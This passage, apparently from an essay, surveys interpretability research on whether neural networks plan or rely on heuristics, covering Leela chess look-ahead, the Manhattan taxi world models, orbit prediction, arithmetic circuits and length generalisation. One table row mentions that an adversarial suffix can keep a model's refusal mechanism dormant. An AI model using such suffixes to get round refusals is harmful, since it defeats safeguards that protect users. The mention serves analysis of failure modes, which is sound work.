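| Pawn to h4, a quiet move | 6.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 17.7% | 4.8% |

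In the earlier layers, the top-ranked moves are ones that a simple rule would suggest, such as giving check or attacking the queen. The sacrifice does not rank first until layer 9.

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to find out which squares matter at each layer. They made a copy of the position with a piece on h6, where it blocks the rook's final check, and inserted activations from the copy into the original, one square and one layer at a time. The largest effect came from h6 in early layers, from h4 in middle layers, and from g6, where the knight lands, in late layers. The square h4 is empty, and neither the knight's move nor Black's reply involves it. It matters because the rook can go there two moves later.

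### Evidence from 22,500 puzzles

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move. They discarded the puzzles that Leela got wrong and those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple patterns might be enough to solve the easier ones. About 22,500 remained. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent takes a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the other 17%.

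They measured each effect as a fall in the log odds of the correct move:

log odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Patching the square where the third move lands, at layer 10, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. By comparison, the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any of the 61 squares with no special role averaged only 0.55, enough to take 50% down to 37%.

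One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In over 10% of puzzles, setting that single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5, enough to take a probability from 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections all at once had a much smaller effect. This is strong evidence about a minority of puzzles, and the network may use other routes in the rest.

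They also found 78 heads, out of 360, whose connections follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with longer solutions, they blocked information from leaving the third move's square through the heads for the piece that would move there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. In the example above, they would block the rook heads at h4, where there is no rook yet. This result is the hardest to explain without look-ahead, because it suggests that the network computes a piece's moves from a square the piece has not reached.

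Finally, a probe on Leela predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. The probe also received the first move's landing square, and the test included only puzzles that Leela had solved.

A sceptic could reply that the network has learned a complicated pattern, "knight sacrifice with a rook ready to reach the open column", and that h4 matters because it is part of that pattern. Discarding the puzzles that a weaker network could solve helps rule out simple patterns as the explanation, but not elaborate ones. Jenner and colleagues say they can't describe exactly how the look-ahead works, and they do not claim that Leela uses it in every position.

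### How far ahead, and in which positions?

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to puzzles with longer solutions. The square of the fifth move also mattered in most types of puzzle. The square of the seventh had a small effect, and probes could predict it only slightly better than they could from an untrained network, so the seventh move is probably close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

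The effect depended heavily on where the moves land:

| The last three moves | Effect of patching the final square |
|---|---|
| The player moves, the opponent lands on the same square, the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| The player moves, the opponent moves elsewhere, the player lands on the opponent's new square | Weak |

This order held for the third and fifth moves, but less clearly for the seventh. An ordinary search program would treat all three cases alike. The network also relies on different heads for different kinds of position. The layer 12 head that Jenner and colleagues found matters most when checkmate is near, and another head in the same layer matters more when it isn't.

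The same head carries information back from the third, fifth or seventh move, depending on where the sacrifice comes in the sequence, so the network doesn't seem to have a separate rule for each depth. This makes the mechanism more general than a list of memorised combinations.

Cruz also tested whether the network compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. From about four million puzzles, he selected 609 in which Leela had no clear preference between two first moves, each leading to a clear continuation. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. You would expect this if the network compares the consequences of both moves, although the effects were smaller than in the puzzles with one line. Even so, Cruz writes that he can't determine whether the behaviour is "true planning or sophisticated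 pattern matching".

### Right answers that disappear

Sandmann and colleagues found that a middle layer often ranks the correct move first, but later layers then rank a worse move above it. They called these cases "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them, using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. The same thing happens in four other Leela networks.

In one of them, the player to move can capture on f1 with the queen and force checkmate. This capture had a probability of 88% at layer 12, 31% at layer 13 and 6% in the output, where a quiet queen move was the most likely at 37%. Simple rules probably helped the correct move too, because it already had 46% at layer 0, before the network could have looked ahead. But another queen capture still had 23% at layer 11 and fell to 3% at layer 12, the layer with the look-ahead head. When the researchers removed that head's connection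 between the third and first moves, the correct move's final probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

The look-ahead mechanism seems to work in most forgotten puzzles. A probe identified the third move's square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The patching results showed the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects.

The network goes wrong in its later layers. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead. The researchers measured the effects of the moves favoured at each layer, such as how much they improved the safety of the player's own king or reduced the opponent's threats. In the late layers, the favoured moves shifted towards safety. When the researchers adjusted the activations at layer 13 to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten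 puzzles.

That figure overstates how many hidden answers the adjustment uncovered. When tested on 10,000 ordinary puzzles with the same adjustment, the network also solved 34% of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices, so making the network more aggressive should help even where it had no correct answer to recover. The adjustment made it fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

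The preference for safety is still useful in most games. Removing the network's final layer lowers its rating from 2268 to 1670, even though much of the forgetting happens in that layer. The training method did not favour the wrong moves either. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93% of its visits on the correct move. The network most likely learned a rule of thumb that works in ordinary positions and applied it to rare ones where it doesn't.

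### A missed checkmate in one

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the layers of a newer Leela network down into features, which are components that each respond to something fairly specific. For example, one feature detects pieces that an enemy pawn can capture, and others track the squares a bishop can reach.

In the main example, White can immediately checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. White's bishop on d3 protects the queen, and Black's rook on f7 can't take the queen because Black's own knight is in the way. The network gave the checkmate 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture.

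The network does use the relevant facts. When the researchers copied the feature for "a rook covers this square" onto h7, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%, as it should if the rook could take the queen. But removing White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, raised the probability to 91.7%. Lin and colleagues trace this to features for the safety of White's pieces. Without the pawn, the network treats White's queen as unprotected where it stands, which favours moving it. A program that calculated one move ahead would find the checkmate with or without the pawn.

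They also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two most likely moves. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average, and by 1.6% when the network was confident. The network therefore seems to assess different moves in parallel, with largely separate considerations for each. In another position, the same method found the kind of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described.

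### How much is look-ahead?

The evidence supports a mixture of look-ahead and pattern recognition. In difficult tactical positions, Leela's network represents particular future moves and uses them to choose its first move. This look-ahead is short and works much better for some sequences than for others. The network also uses many rules about captures, checks and safety, which produce candidate moves in the early layers and can outweigh the look-ahead in the last layers.

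It also falls well short of a proper search. In the forgotten puzzle with the capture on f1, the network's separate estimate of who will win gave the player to move a 1.4% chance. After the correct move, the estimate for that player rose to 99.8%. A search program that had found the forced checkmate would have counted the first position as won too. Monroe and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of gap generally makes the network play worse. When their network evaluated the board after every legal move and picked the best, it solved 97.2% of puzzles instead of 93.5%, but used about 20 times as much computation.

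Other chess networks also seem to depend heavily on familiar patterns. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) turned up the skill setting of Maia-3 and found that deeper attention layers contributed more. The shift was largest for knight forks, but no larger for checkmates in three moves than for checkmates in one, so the type of tactic mattered more than how far ahead the solution lay. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that another network, rated 2750 at ordinary chess, drops closer to amateur level when the pieces start on shuffled squares.

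A wrong move is therefore poor evidence that a network can't look ahead. Judging by Sandmann and colleagues' figures, an earlier layer had solved about 450 (40%) of the 1,140 ordinary puzzles their network got wrong. Simple rules probably produced some of those early solutions by luck. But in many puzzles of this kind, the researchers found the correct continuation inside the network and showed that it was still raising the probability of the right move, though not by enough for the network to choose it.

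## Does reliance on narrow rules make models fail on new cases?

Step 2 of the sceptical argument is that narrow rules do not generalise to cases unlike those in training. The best-known evidence is the study of driving directions in Manhattan that Mims described in his column. Its models failed on unfamiliar routes, some of them completely. But in 2026 other researchers looked inside one of these models and found a largely accurate map of the city, so narrow rules can't fully explain the failures.

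### Learning Manhattan from directions

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether transformers can learn a street map from directions alone. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "N, NW, NE, E". The researchers began with records of real taxi rides in Manhattan, but these contain only the two ends of each ride. They therefore generated the routes themselves, in three ways:

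| Training routes | Number of routes | Size of model |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 89 million weights |
| Shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths | 31 million | 1.5 billion weights |
| Random walks through the streets | 91 million | 1.5 billion weights |

The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. On new pairs of starting points and destinations, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

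Vafa and colleagues warn that making legal moves is weak evidence that a model accurately tracks the state of a game. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, yet it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns usually fill up only near the end of the game.

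They therefore devised a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model should accept the same onward directions after both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the random-walk model scored 0.50 and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05. General-purpose language models had similar trouble with logic puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people, but scored only 0.21 on whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike.

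The researchers also had the random-walk model produce 6,400 routes and drew a map on which those routes would be possible. Their method added a false street only when a route didn't fit the real map. The resulting map still had streets that pointed in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. When they put random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one, so random errors could not explain the distortions.

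### What happened after a detour

To test the models on unfamiliar routes, the researchers sometimes replaced a model's chosen move with a different legal one. The table shows the share of valid routes:

| Chance of a detour at each move | Shortest-path model, random detours | Random-walk model, random detours | Random-walk model, worst-case detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
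| 10% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% | 51% |

(In a worst-case detour, the taxi takes the legal move that the model ranked lowest.)

Public accounts described this result less precisely. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa said that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. Mims also wrote that performance plummeted when the team blocked 1% of the roads. In the experiment, each move had a 1% chance of a forced detour, and the streets stayed open. The sharp drop also happened only in the two models trained on shortest paths, while the strange map in the paper's main figure came from the random-walk model. Mims's account reads as if one model had both problems.

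The difference between the models supports a limited version of step 2. A model trained only on shortest paths has no examples of a taxi leaving one, so even a single detour is a new case for it. The random-walk model trained on more routes, but the variety of those routes probably mattered most, as variety seems to have for the Othello networks trained on random and championship games. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because the second shortest-path model was as large as the random-walk model and its performance also collapsed.

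### The map inside the random-walk model

Vafa and colleagues used the models' outputs to judge their maps. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activations. For each intersection, they averaged the activations when the taxi was there to get a direction representing that intersection. With these directions, they could read the taxi's position at layer 18 (of 48) with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

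The researchers then tested whether the model uses this information. In each test, the taxi was one move from its destination, and they edited the activations to place it at another intersection that required a different move. On average, the edit raised the probability of the correct move for the new position from 10% to 57%. On a smaller set of cases, the model chose that move 93% of the time after the edit and never without it.

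The model also represents which streets connect the intersections. When the researchers inserted an intersection's direction and then gave the model a move, the direction for the correct next intersection grew the most for 77% of the streets tested and was among the five that grew most for 93%. The model's map is therefore imperfect, but much less tangled than the reconstruction.

To reach a destination, the model combines the map with what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a representation of the destination's direction. The map raises the scores of legal moves, and the compass raises the scores of moves towards the goal. When the researchers removed the compass, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that arrived fell from 94% to 23% for the most distant destinations. The compass amounts to a rule of thumb, "head towards the goal", and it makes the model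 much better at reaching distant destinations.

### How the taxi gets lost

Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the illegal moves to the step that locates the taxi on the map, rather than to flaws in the map itself. The model packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activations, so the directions that represent them overlap, and a signal for one intersection also weakly activates others. This does no harm while the signal for the taxi's true position is strong. When that signal weakens and noise builds up, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the model may then choose a move that is legal there but impossible where the taxi is.

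Many of these errors have no effect, because the model represents intersections with the same legal moves similarly. If it confuses two intersections where the taxi can go only north or east, its next move will still be legal. It can then recover the taxi's position from the places the taxi has recently passed.

The model's errors cluster in rides unlike those in training. The shortest path between endpoints was typically 32 moves for the routes used to reconstruct the map, compared with nine for the training routes. The model made an illegal move on 8.5% of the reconstruction routes. More than half of these errors came after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go, which is true of only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides. Vafa and colleagues compared the model with random errors that matched its error rate but not this clustering.

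Two interventions support the explanation that the model fails because it loses track of the taxi. When the researchers weakened the position signal and added noise in rides that were going well, the model began to make illegal moves. When they strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides with no illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, which eliminated about two-thirds of the faulty rides. With frequent worst-case detours, however, success rose only from 63% to 72%, about a quarter of the possible improvement, so losing track of the taxi is probably not the only problem there.

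The re-examination also supports part of the original study, because the two models trained on shortest paths do seem to lack a good map. The researchers could reliably read only 13% of intersections in one model and 17% in the other, and both models failed almost every ride with frequent worst-case detours.

The disagreement over the random-walk model is partly about definitions. Vafa and colleagues count a model as having recovered the map only if it accepts exactly the valid routes, and this one doesn't. Beckmann and colleagues ask what the model represents and uses. A sceptic could fairly reply that a map is of limited use to a model that loses track of its position on long routes. The model did fail on unfamiliar cases, as predicted in step 2, but the evidence goes against Vafa's explanation to Mims that it had learned separate rules for many situations. Vafa's group doesn't appear to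 have published a reply.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

In a second study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the physics behind them. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of where planets would go next explained more than 99.99% of the variation in their positions. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance between them:

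F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers trained the model further on a small number of correct forces, but it predicted the rest poorly. They then had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions in each of five groups of solar systems. The program found a different formula for each group, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five left out distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law.

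Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had separate heuristics for separate tasks, and cite the arithmetic and Othello studies in support. The experiment shows that the model's skill at predicting orbits didn't carry over to predicting forces. The strange formulas are weaker evidence about how the model works, because a search program will find some formula for any set of bad predictions, whether or not the model computes anything like it.

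The same researchers found a similar result in Othello. When they trained sequence models further to output the whole board, the predicted boards were often wrong but still had the same legal moves as the real ones. Probes have read the board almost perfectly from Othello-GPT's activations. Both results can be true because a network can represent something accurately and still fail to use it when learning a new task from limited data.

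*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific reason for the missing law. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so neighbouring positions started out as unrelated symbols. The model never fully learned how they were arranged, and a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in its representation. A model that can't represent positions accurately will struggle to work out distances, which it needs to calculate forces.

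Liu and colleagues gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise in training so that small errors would not build up. What the networks learned then depended on how many past positions they could see:

| Past positions available | Fit for the forces | Fit for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

(The fit is the share of variation, R², that a linear probe explains.)

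When given only two positions, the networks represented Newton's forces almost perfectly. When given 100, they represented the size and shape of the ellipse, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton, and their long-range predictions were better. Neither representation looks like a collection of separate rules for separate solar systems. The evidence comes from probes on a simplified problem, so it shows what the networks represent but not whether they use it. Still, it suggests that the original failure came partly from how the researchers presented the data. It also shows that a model can fail a test for one general method because it has learned a different one.

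### The same sum in digits, words and code

The same problem in a different format is a milder kind of new case. Llama-3-8B gets 97% of a set of multiplications right when they are written as Python code, 75% as symbols, and 65% as word problems. Naganna and colleagues tested whether this gap arises because the model uses different neurons for each format. They found that the most important neurons overlap across formats, and that the shared ones preserve most of the model's arithmetic when the other late-layer neurons are set to their average values.

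They then took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

The researchers conclude that most such failures come from the state of a shared mechanism. That is reasonable, but the repair is less impressive than the percentage makes it look. Many of these neurons respond to the result of the calculation, so copying their activations may give the failed run the right answer. The experiment shows that the later steps work when they receive the right information, but not that the model was close to finding the answer itself, or where the earlier steps went wrong.

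de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested a related idea without repairing anything. They gave 13 models the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in the words of three languages. For each format, they identified the 1% of neurons that contributed most to the model's own answers, whether right or wrong.

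| Format | Example | Median accuracy | Share of neurons in common with digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 44 + 22 = | 87% | |
| English | forty-four plus twenty-two equals | 36% | About 25% |
| Spanish | cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a | 18% | About 14% |
| Italian | quarantaquattro più ventidue fa | 7% | About 13% |

Models whose English and digit circuits overlapped more were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75). The pattern was weaker in Spanish, and in Italian it could have been due to chance.

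The same measure helped predict which problems a model would get right. When a model barely used its digit circuit on a problem in words, it almost always got the answer wrong. When it did use the circuit, it was more likely to be right but still often failed. The model's uncertainty about its next token was a slightly better predictor in English and a much better one in Spanish, but the circuit measure still adds information. The results suggest that models fail on many reworded sums because they don't use the mechanism that works for digits. De Varda and colleagues caution that they measured which neurons the formats share, and don't know what those neurons compute.

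### Four ways for a sound mechanism to fail

Queloz and Beckmann distinguish four ways in which a model can contain a sound mechanism and still give a wrong answer:

| Problem | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant | The mechanism stays inactive | A suffix added to a dangerous request can stop a model from activating its refusal mechanism |
| Misapplied | The mechanism is active but works on the wrong information | The Manhattan model uses a good map but puts the taxi in the wrong place |
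| Outvoted | Other mechanisms push harder for a wrong answer | A model rejects a valid argument because its premises sound absurd |
| Short of computation | The model has to answer before it can finish the work | A model that fails in one forward pass may succeed if it can write out its steps |

The reworded sums probably belong in the first row, although the evidence doesn't rule out the second. Queloz and Beckmann's own arithmetic example of dormancy, the rules in Llama models that respond only to certain ranges of numbers, is less convincing. If no rule covers a problem, the model has no suitable mechanism to activate, which is the kind of failure that step 2 describes. The list also lacks a row for the Llama model that adds months correctly but can't convert the total back into a month.

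*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that the parts of a model favoring a wrong answer can outweigh the parts favoring the right one. It tested seven language models on a very simple task, completing lines of code that needed between one and four closing parentheses. Each number of parentheses had its own token, so the models only had to pick the right one. All seven were perfect with one or two, but most did badly with three or four, and the GPT-2 models never got four right.

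The researchers then measured which of the four tokens each attention head and neuron favoured. Most of the accurate ones were reliable for only one number of parentheses, and many raised the scores of right and wrong tokens together. In CodeLlama-7B, however, one head out of 1,024 was right almost every time for all four tokens. It attends mainly to the first function name in the line that still needs closing. The full model averaged 96%, so the rest of the model slightly lowered accuracy on these problems.

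Rai and colleagues ranked the attention heads and neurons by reliability and increased the output of the most reliable ones by 10% to 100%. This raised some models' accuracy on the hardest problems from 0% to around 100% without reducing their general coding ability. The same method improved one model's arithmetic by about 20 percentage points.

This is good evidence that the models already contained useful information that other components were overriding. It doesn't show that they all had a general method for counting parentheses. The researchers counted a component as sound if it was at least 70% accurate for two of the four numbers, and no head in the three smaller GPT-2 models reached 70% for more than two. They also used problems with known answers to choose which components to strengthen. A few partly reliable rules, with the right weights, could therefore have produced the improvement.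 The look-ahead in Leela is a stronger example of an overridden mechanism, because the researchers there traced the correct continuation itself.

### What errors and successes show

Whatever its cause, a failure shows that the system is unreliable on that kind of problem. The accurate map inside the model doesn't help a driver who follows its directions to a street that doesn't exist. Someone deciding whether to use the Manhattan model for long journeys should care about the 8.5% of rides with an illegal move, and would be right to test it with detours first.

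Whether a failure will last depends on its cause. The shortest-path models probably needed more varied routes to learn a better map. Small changes to a few components removed the parentheses errors in some models without retraining. If a model runs short of computation, letting it write out its steps may be enough. A test score alone doesn't show which cause is responsible, so it is poor evidence that a weakness is permanent.

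High accuracy on ordinary cases can also hide a model's reliance on a narrow rule. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The model did this reliably, but partly by using the names of actors who appeared mostly in one kind of review. When the researchers swapped in an actor associated with the opposite verdict, the model often changed its answer, so in this case the narrow rule did cause the failure.

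## When does a collection of rules count as a general method?

A collection of narrow rules can amount to a method that never fails, even though a single narrow rule can cause errors, as when a rule about actors' names made GPT-2 misjudge film reviews. In a discussion of the students' report on Othello-GPT, one commenter described a fast circuit for adding numbers in which every component makes a simple local check and none appears to be adding. The circuit as a whole still adds perfectly, so finding many narrow rules in a network is not enough to show that its competence is shallow.

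### An adder made of local checks

People add column by column because each carry depends on the columns to its right. Fast circuits avoid the wait by working out every carry at once. Take two three-digit binary numbers, whose columns stand for ones, twos and fours. Six checks are enough to find all the carries, and any one of the checks for a column is enough to produce a carry there:

| Carry into | Check | Holds for 011 + 101? |
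|---|---|---|
| Twos | Ones column has two 1s | Yes |
| Fours | Twos column has two 1s | No |
| Fours | Twos column has at least one 1, ones column has two | Yes |
| Eights | Fours column has two 1s | No |
| Eights | Fours column has at least one 1, twos column has two | No |
| Eights | Fours and twos columns have at least one 1 each, ones column has two | Yes |

A digit of the answer is 1 when its column, including any carry, holds an odd number of 1s. In 011 + 101 (3 + 5), the ones, twos and fours columns each hold two 1s and the eights column holds only a carried 1, so the answer is 1000, or 8. A circuit can run all the carry checks at the same time. With this design, adding 64-digit binary numbers takes 2,080 checks but no more steps than adding shorter ones, as long as each component can take many inputs at once, as neurons do.

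Suppose a researcher who didn't know this circuit's design switched off the longest check, which is active on nine of the 64 possible sums. The circuit would then answer 0 instead of 8 for 1 + 7, 3 + 5, 5 + 3 and 7 + 1. It would still get the other five right, because another check supplies the same carry. To the researcher, the missing check would look very much like a heuristic for sums that come to 8, with other heuristics as partial backup. You would therefore expect ablations that damage only some sums, like those in the arithmetic studies, whether the system was a bag of heuristics or a perfect parallel adder.

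The adder's checks do differ from a rule of thumb in one way, because a carry is certain whenever one of them is active. The Othello neuron for A4, by contrast, was sometimes wrong.

### One recipe for every size

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a three-digit adder can't add four-digit numbers. Theorists therefore study families of circuits, one for each input size. The circuits in a family can be unrelated, so each could in principle have the right answers built in, even for problems that no program can solve.

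*AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), a post on a complexity theory blog, explains that uniformity rules this out. A family of circuits is uniform if one easy computation produces the circuit for any size. The adders are uniform because one sentence describes all their checks: a column receives a carry if some column to its right has two 1s and every column in between has at least one. On this view, an algorithm for a parallel machine is a short recipe for building the circuit at every size, and you may not be able to see the recipe in any one circuit.

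The 1,036 patterns that make a move legal in Othello have such a recipe too. Each pattern starts at an empty square, runs in a straight line over one or more of the opponent's discs, and ends on one of the player's own. On a 10×10 board, the same recipe generates 2,256 patterns. Nobody has found a comparable recipe for the rules that determine who owns each disc, and researchers have traced too few of those rules to know whether one exists.

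The blog post treats the weights of a trained network as a nonuniform circuit, because developers train new weights for a larger network. Its author used to think nonuniformity rarely helped in practice, but now concludes from the success of AI that these circuits are far more powerful than anyone would have expected. So a network without a recipe can still be very capable at the sizes it was trained for, though this doesn't show that it works at other sizes.

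### Sixty moves in eight layers

Othello-GPT has too few layers to replay a game move by move, so it may have to use local rules. A layer in a transformer can use only what earlier layers have computed, even about earlier moves. Suppose layer 4 computes which discs a move flips. It can't do the same for the next move, because that requires the updated board, which is only available from layer 5 on. Updating the board one move at a time would therefore take at least one layer per move. Rules that combine partial information about many moves and are usually right could be close to the best the model can do.

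Some tasks with many steps have shortcuts, which weakens this argument. *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* proves that a transformer can follow a chain of *k* references with a number of layers proportional to log *k*. The usual method is to combine references in pairs, then combine the pairs, so that six rounds cover 64 references. Something similar might work for Othello if a network could summarise the combined effect of several moves before it knows the board they act on. That seems hard, because the discs a move flips depend on the board. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that many important problems, including some puzzles in which every blank depends on the others, have no parallel shortcut.

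The best test of how depth affects what a model learns uses a simpler task. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, gave transformers a graph of points and links and asked which pairs of points were connected by a path. Each layer can join three stretches of path found by the previous layer, so a model with L layers can handle paths of up to 3^L links, or nine links with two layers. The researchers proved that this limit is exact for a simplified transformer and found the same limit in a standard one.

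A model can also use a shortcut and guess that two points are connected if both have many links. A two-layer model trained on random networks of 20 points was almost perfect on new networks of the same kind. But it got almost none right when the points formed two separate chains of ten, even though the longest path in these chains, at nine links, was short enough for the model to handle.

Ye and colleagues trace this failure to the training examples. The exact method can't handle paths of more than nine links, so training on examples with longer paths favors the shortcut. When they trained the same kind of model only on networks with paths of up to nine links, it learned the exact method and solved the chains. Models trained on examples that were too easy also failed, because they didn't learn to handle longer paths.

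So a depth limit can lead a model to learn heuristics even for problems it could solve exactly. The long games in Othello-GPT's training might have had the same effect, though nobody seems to have tested this by training it on short games first.

### Longer numbers and larger boards

A sceptic can accept all of this and reply that a recipe on paper doesn't help a network that doesn't contain it. Training on an 8×8 board produces detectors for that board. Nothing in the network generates the other 1,220 patterns needed for a 10×10 board, so even if someone added tokens for the extra squares, the network would have to learn those patterns from new games. The same goes for a model that has learned separate rules for three-digit numbers and is then given a ten-digit one.

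Experiments on small transformers strongly support this reply. According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), ordinary transformers trained on additions up to a certain length fail on longer ones. They do much better at counting, sorting and finding the most common item in a list. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposed an explanation: transformers tend to succeed on longer inputs when a short program that uses only operations suited to a transformer can solve the task at every length. The researchers then used this idea to get small transformers to add numbers much longer than those in their training.

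*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a theorem. In an idealised form of training, the learner picks the simplest transformer that fits all inputs up to half the maximum length. Once the inputs are long enough, the chosen transformer is guaranteed to work at the full length if and only if a single idealised transformer, with some limits on how it uses position, can do the task at all lengths. This is close to uniformity, but the theorem doesn't specify how long the inputs must be, and real training doesn't follow the idealised procedure.

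How short the program is turns out to matter too. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, showed that for two classes of tasks, the number of training examples that guarantees success grows exponentially with the size of the smallest program. They compared two tasks on strings of a's and b's:

| Task | A program for it | Examples that are enough |
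|---|---|---|
| Are there more than *k* a's? | One comparison with *k* | Polynomial in *k* |
| Is the number of a's even, and at most *k*? | A list: exactly 0, or 2, or 4, and so on up to *k* | Exponential in *k* |

These are upper bounds, so training might succeed with less. But in experiments, models generalized to longer strings much better on the comparison task than on checking for an even number of a's, where they failed even when *k* was only 50. "An even number of a's" is short in English, but it takes a long program in the operations available to a transformer. That program is practically a bag of rules. Each rule is exact, but a network has to learn many of them.

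### When partial rules fix the answer

Queloz and Beckmann think that people often dismiss a model's competence too quickly when they find a heuristic inside it. They call the mistake the heuristic exclusion fallacy:

1. In some set of cases, a model's performance on a task depends partly on a cheap heuristic.
2. By itself, the heuristic would not be sound circuitry for that task.
3. So the performance does not come from sound circuitry.
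4. So the performance does not show understanding.

The term "sound circuitry" refers to parts of a model that give good reason to trust its answers. The states of those parts must correspond, not just by accident, to the things and relationships that matter for the task. The model's computation must use that correspondence in a way that would make it reliable across a stated range of cases if nothing else interfered. Soundness comes in degrees and does not require a general algorithm.

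In one medical example, Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure and pain in her upper abdomen, and suggested asking about visual disturbances. Anthropic's researchers found that the symptoms activated a representation of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which led the model to favour asking about other symptoms of that condition. When they suppressed this representation, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis.

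Statement 3 doesn't follow from 1 and 2, because both premises are true of each check in the fast adder, yet the whole circuit adds perfectly. Queloz and Beckmann's own example is how Claude adds 36 and 59, with one path for the rough size and another for the last digit. Whether those paths amount to a general method depends on the accuracy of the rough estimate. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the nearest one is always right if the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 92 leads to 95, but an estimate of 89 would lead to 85. The two paths together always give the right sum if Claude's estimates always stay within that margin, and usually give it if the estimates usually do. Tracing a few sums can't show which is true.

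*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes a rule that usually works but can fail. Some language models produce the answer to an addition from left to right, so a digit can depend on a carry from a column they haven't reached yet. Their accuracy fits a rule that looks only one column ahead. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the hundreds digits add up to 6 and the tens digits to 28. The tens column reaches 30 only if the ones column carries at least 2, so a rule that ignores the ones column can't determine whether the answer starts with 8 or 9. The rule gets the first digit right in 97% of additions of two numbers but only 88% of additions of four. The fast adder also uses local rules, but it has extra ones for carries that travel through several columns.

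Partial rules add up to a general method when together they rank the right answer above all others for every input in the intended range. If they leave several answers tied for first or rank a wrong one first on some inputs, they only correlate with the right answer.

Queloz and Beckmann are right that step 3 doesn't follow, but it could still be true of a particular model. A sceptic can drop the argument from single heuristics and test the whole collection instead. Their definition makes soundness relative to a range of cases, so anyone who uses it should state the range before testing. Otherwise, defenders of almost any mechanism could make it pass by narrowing the range to exclude its failures.

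### Is a bag of heuristics all there is?

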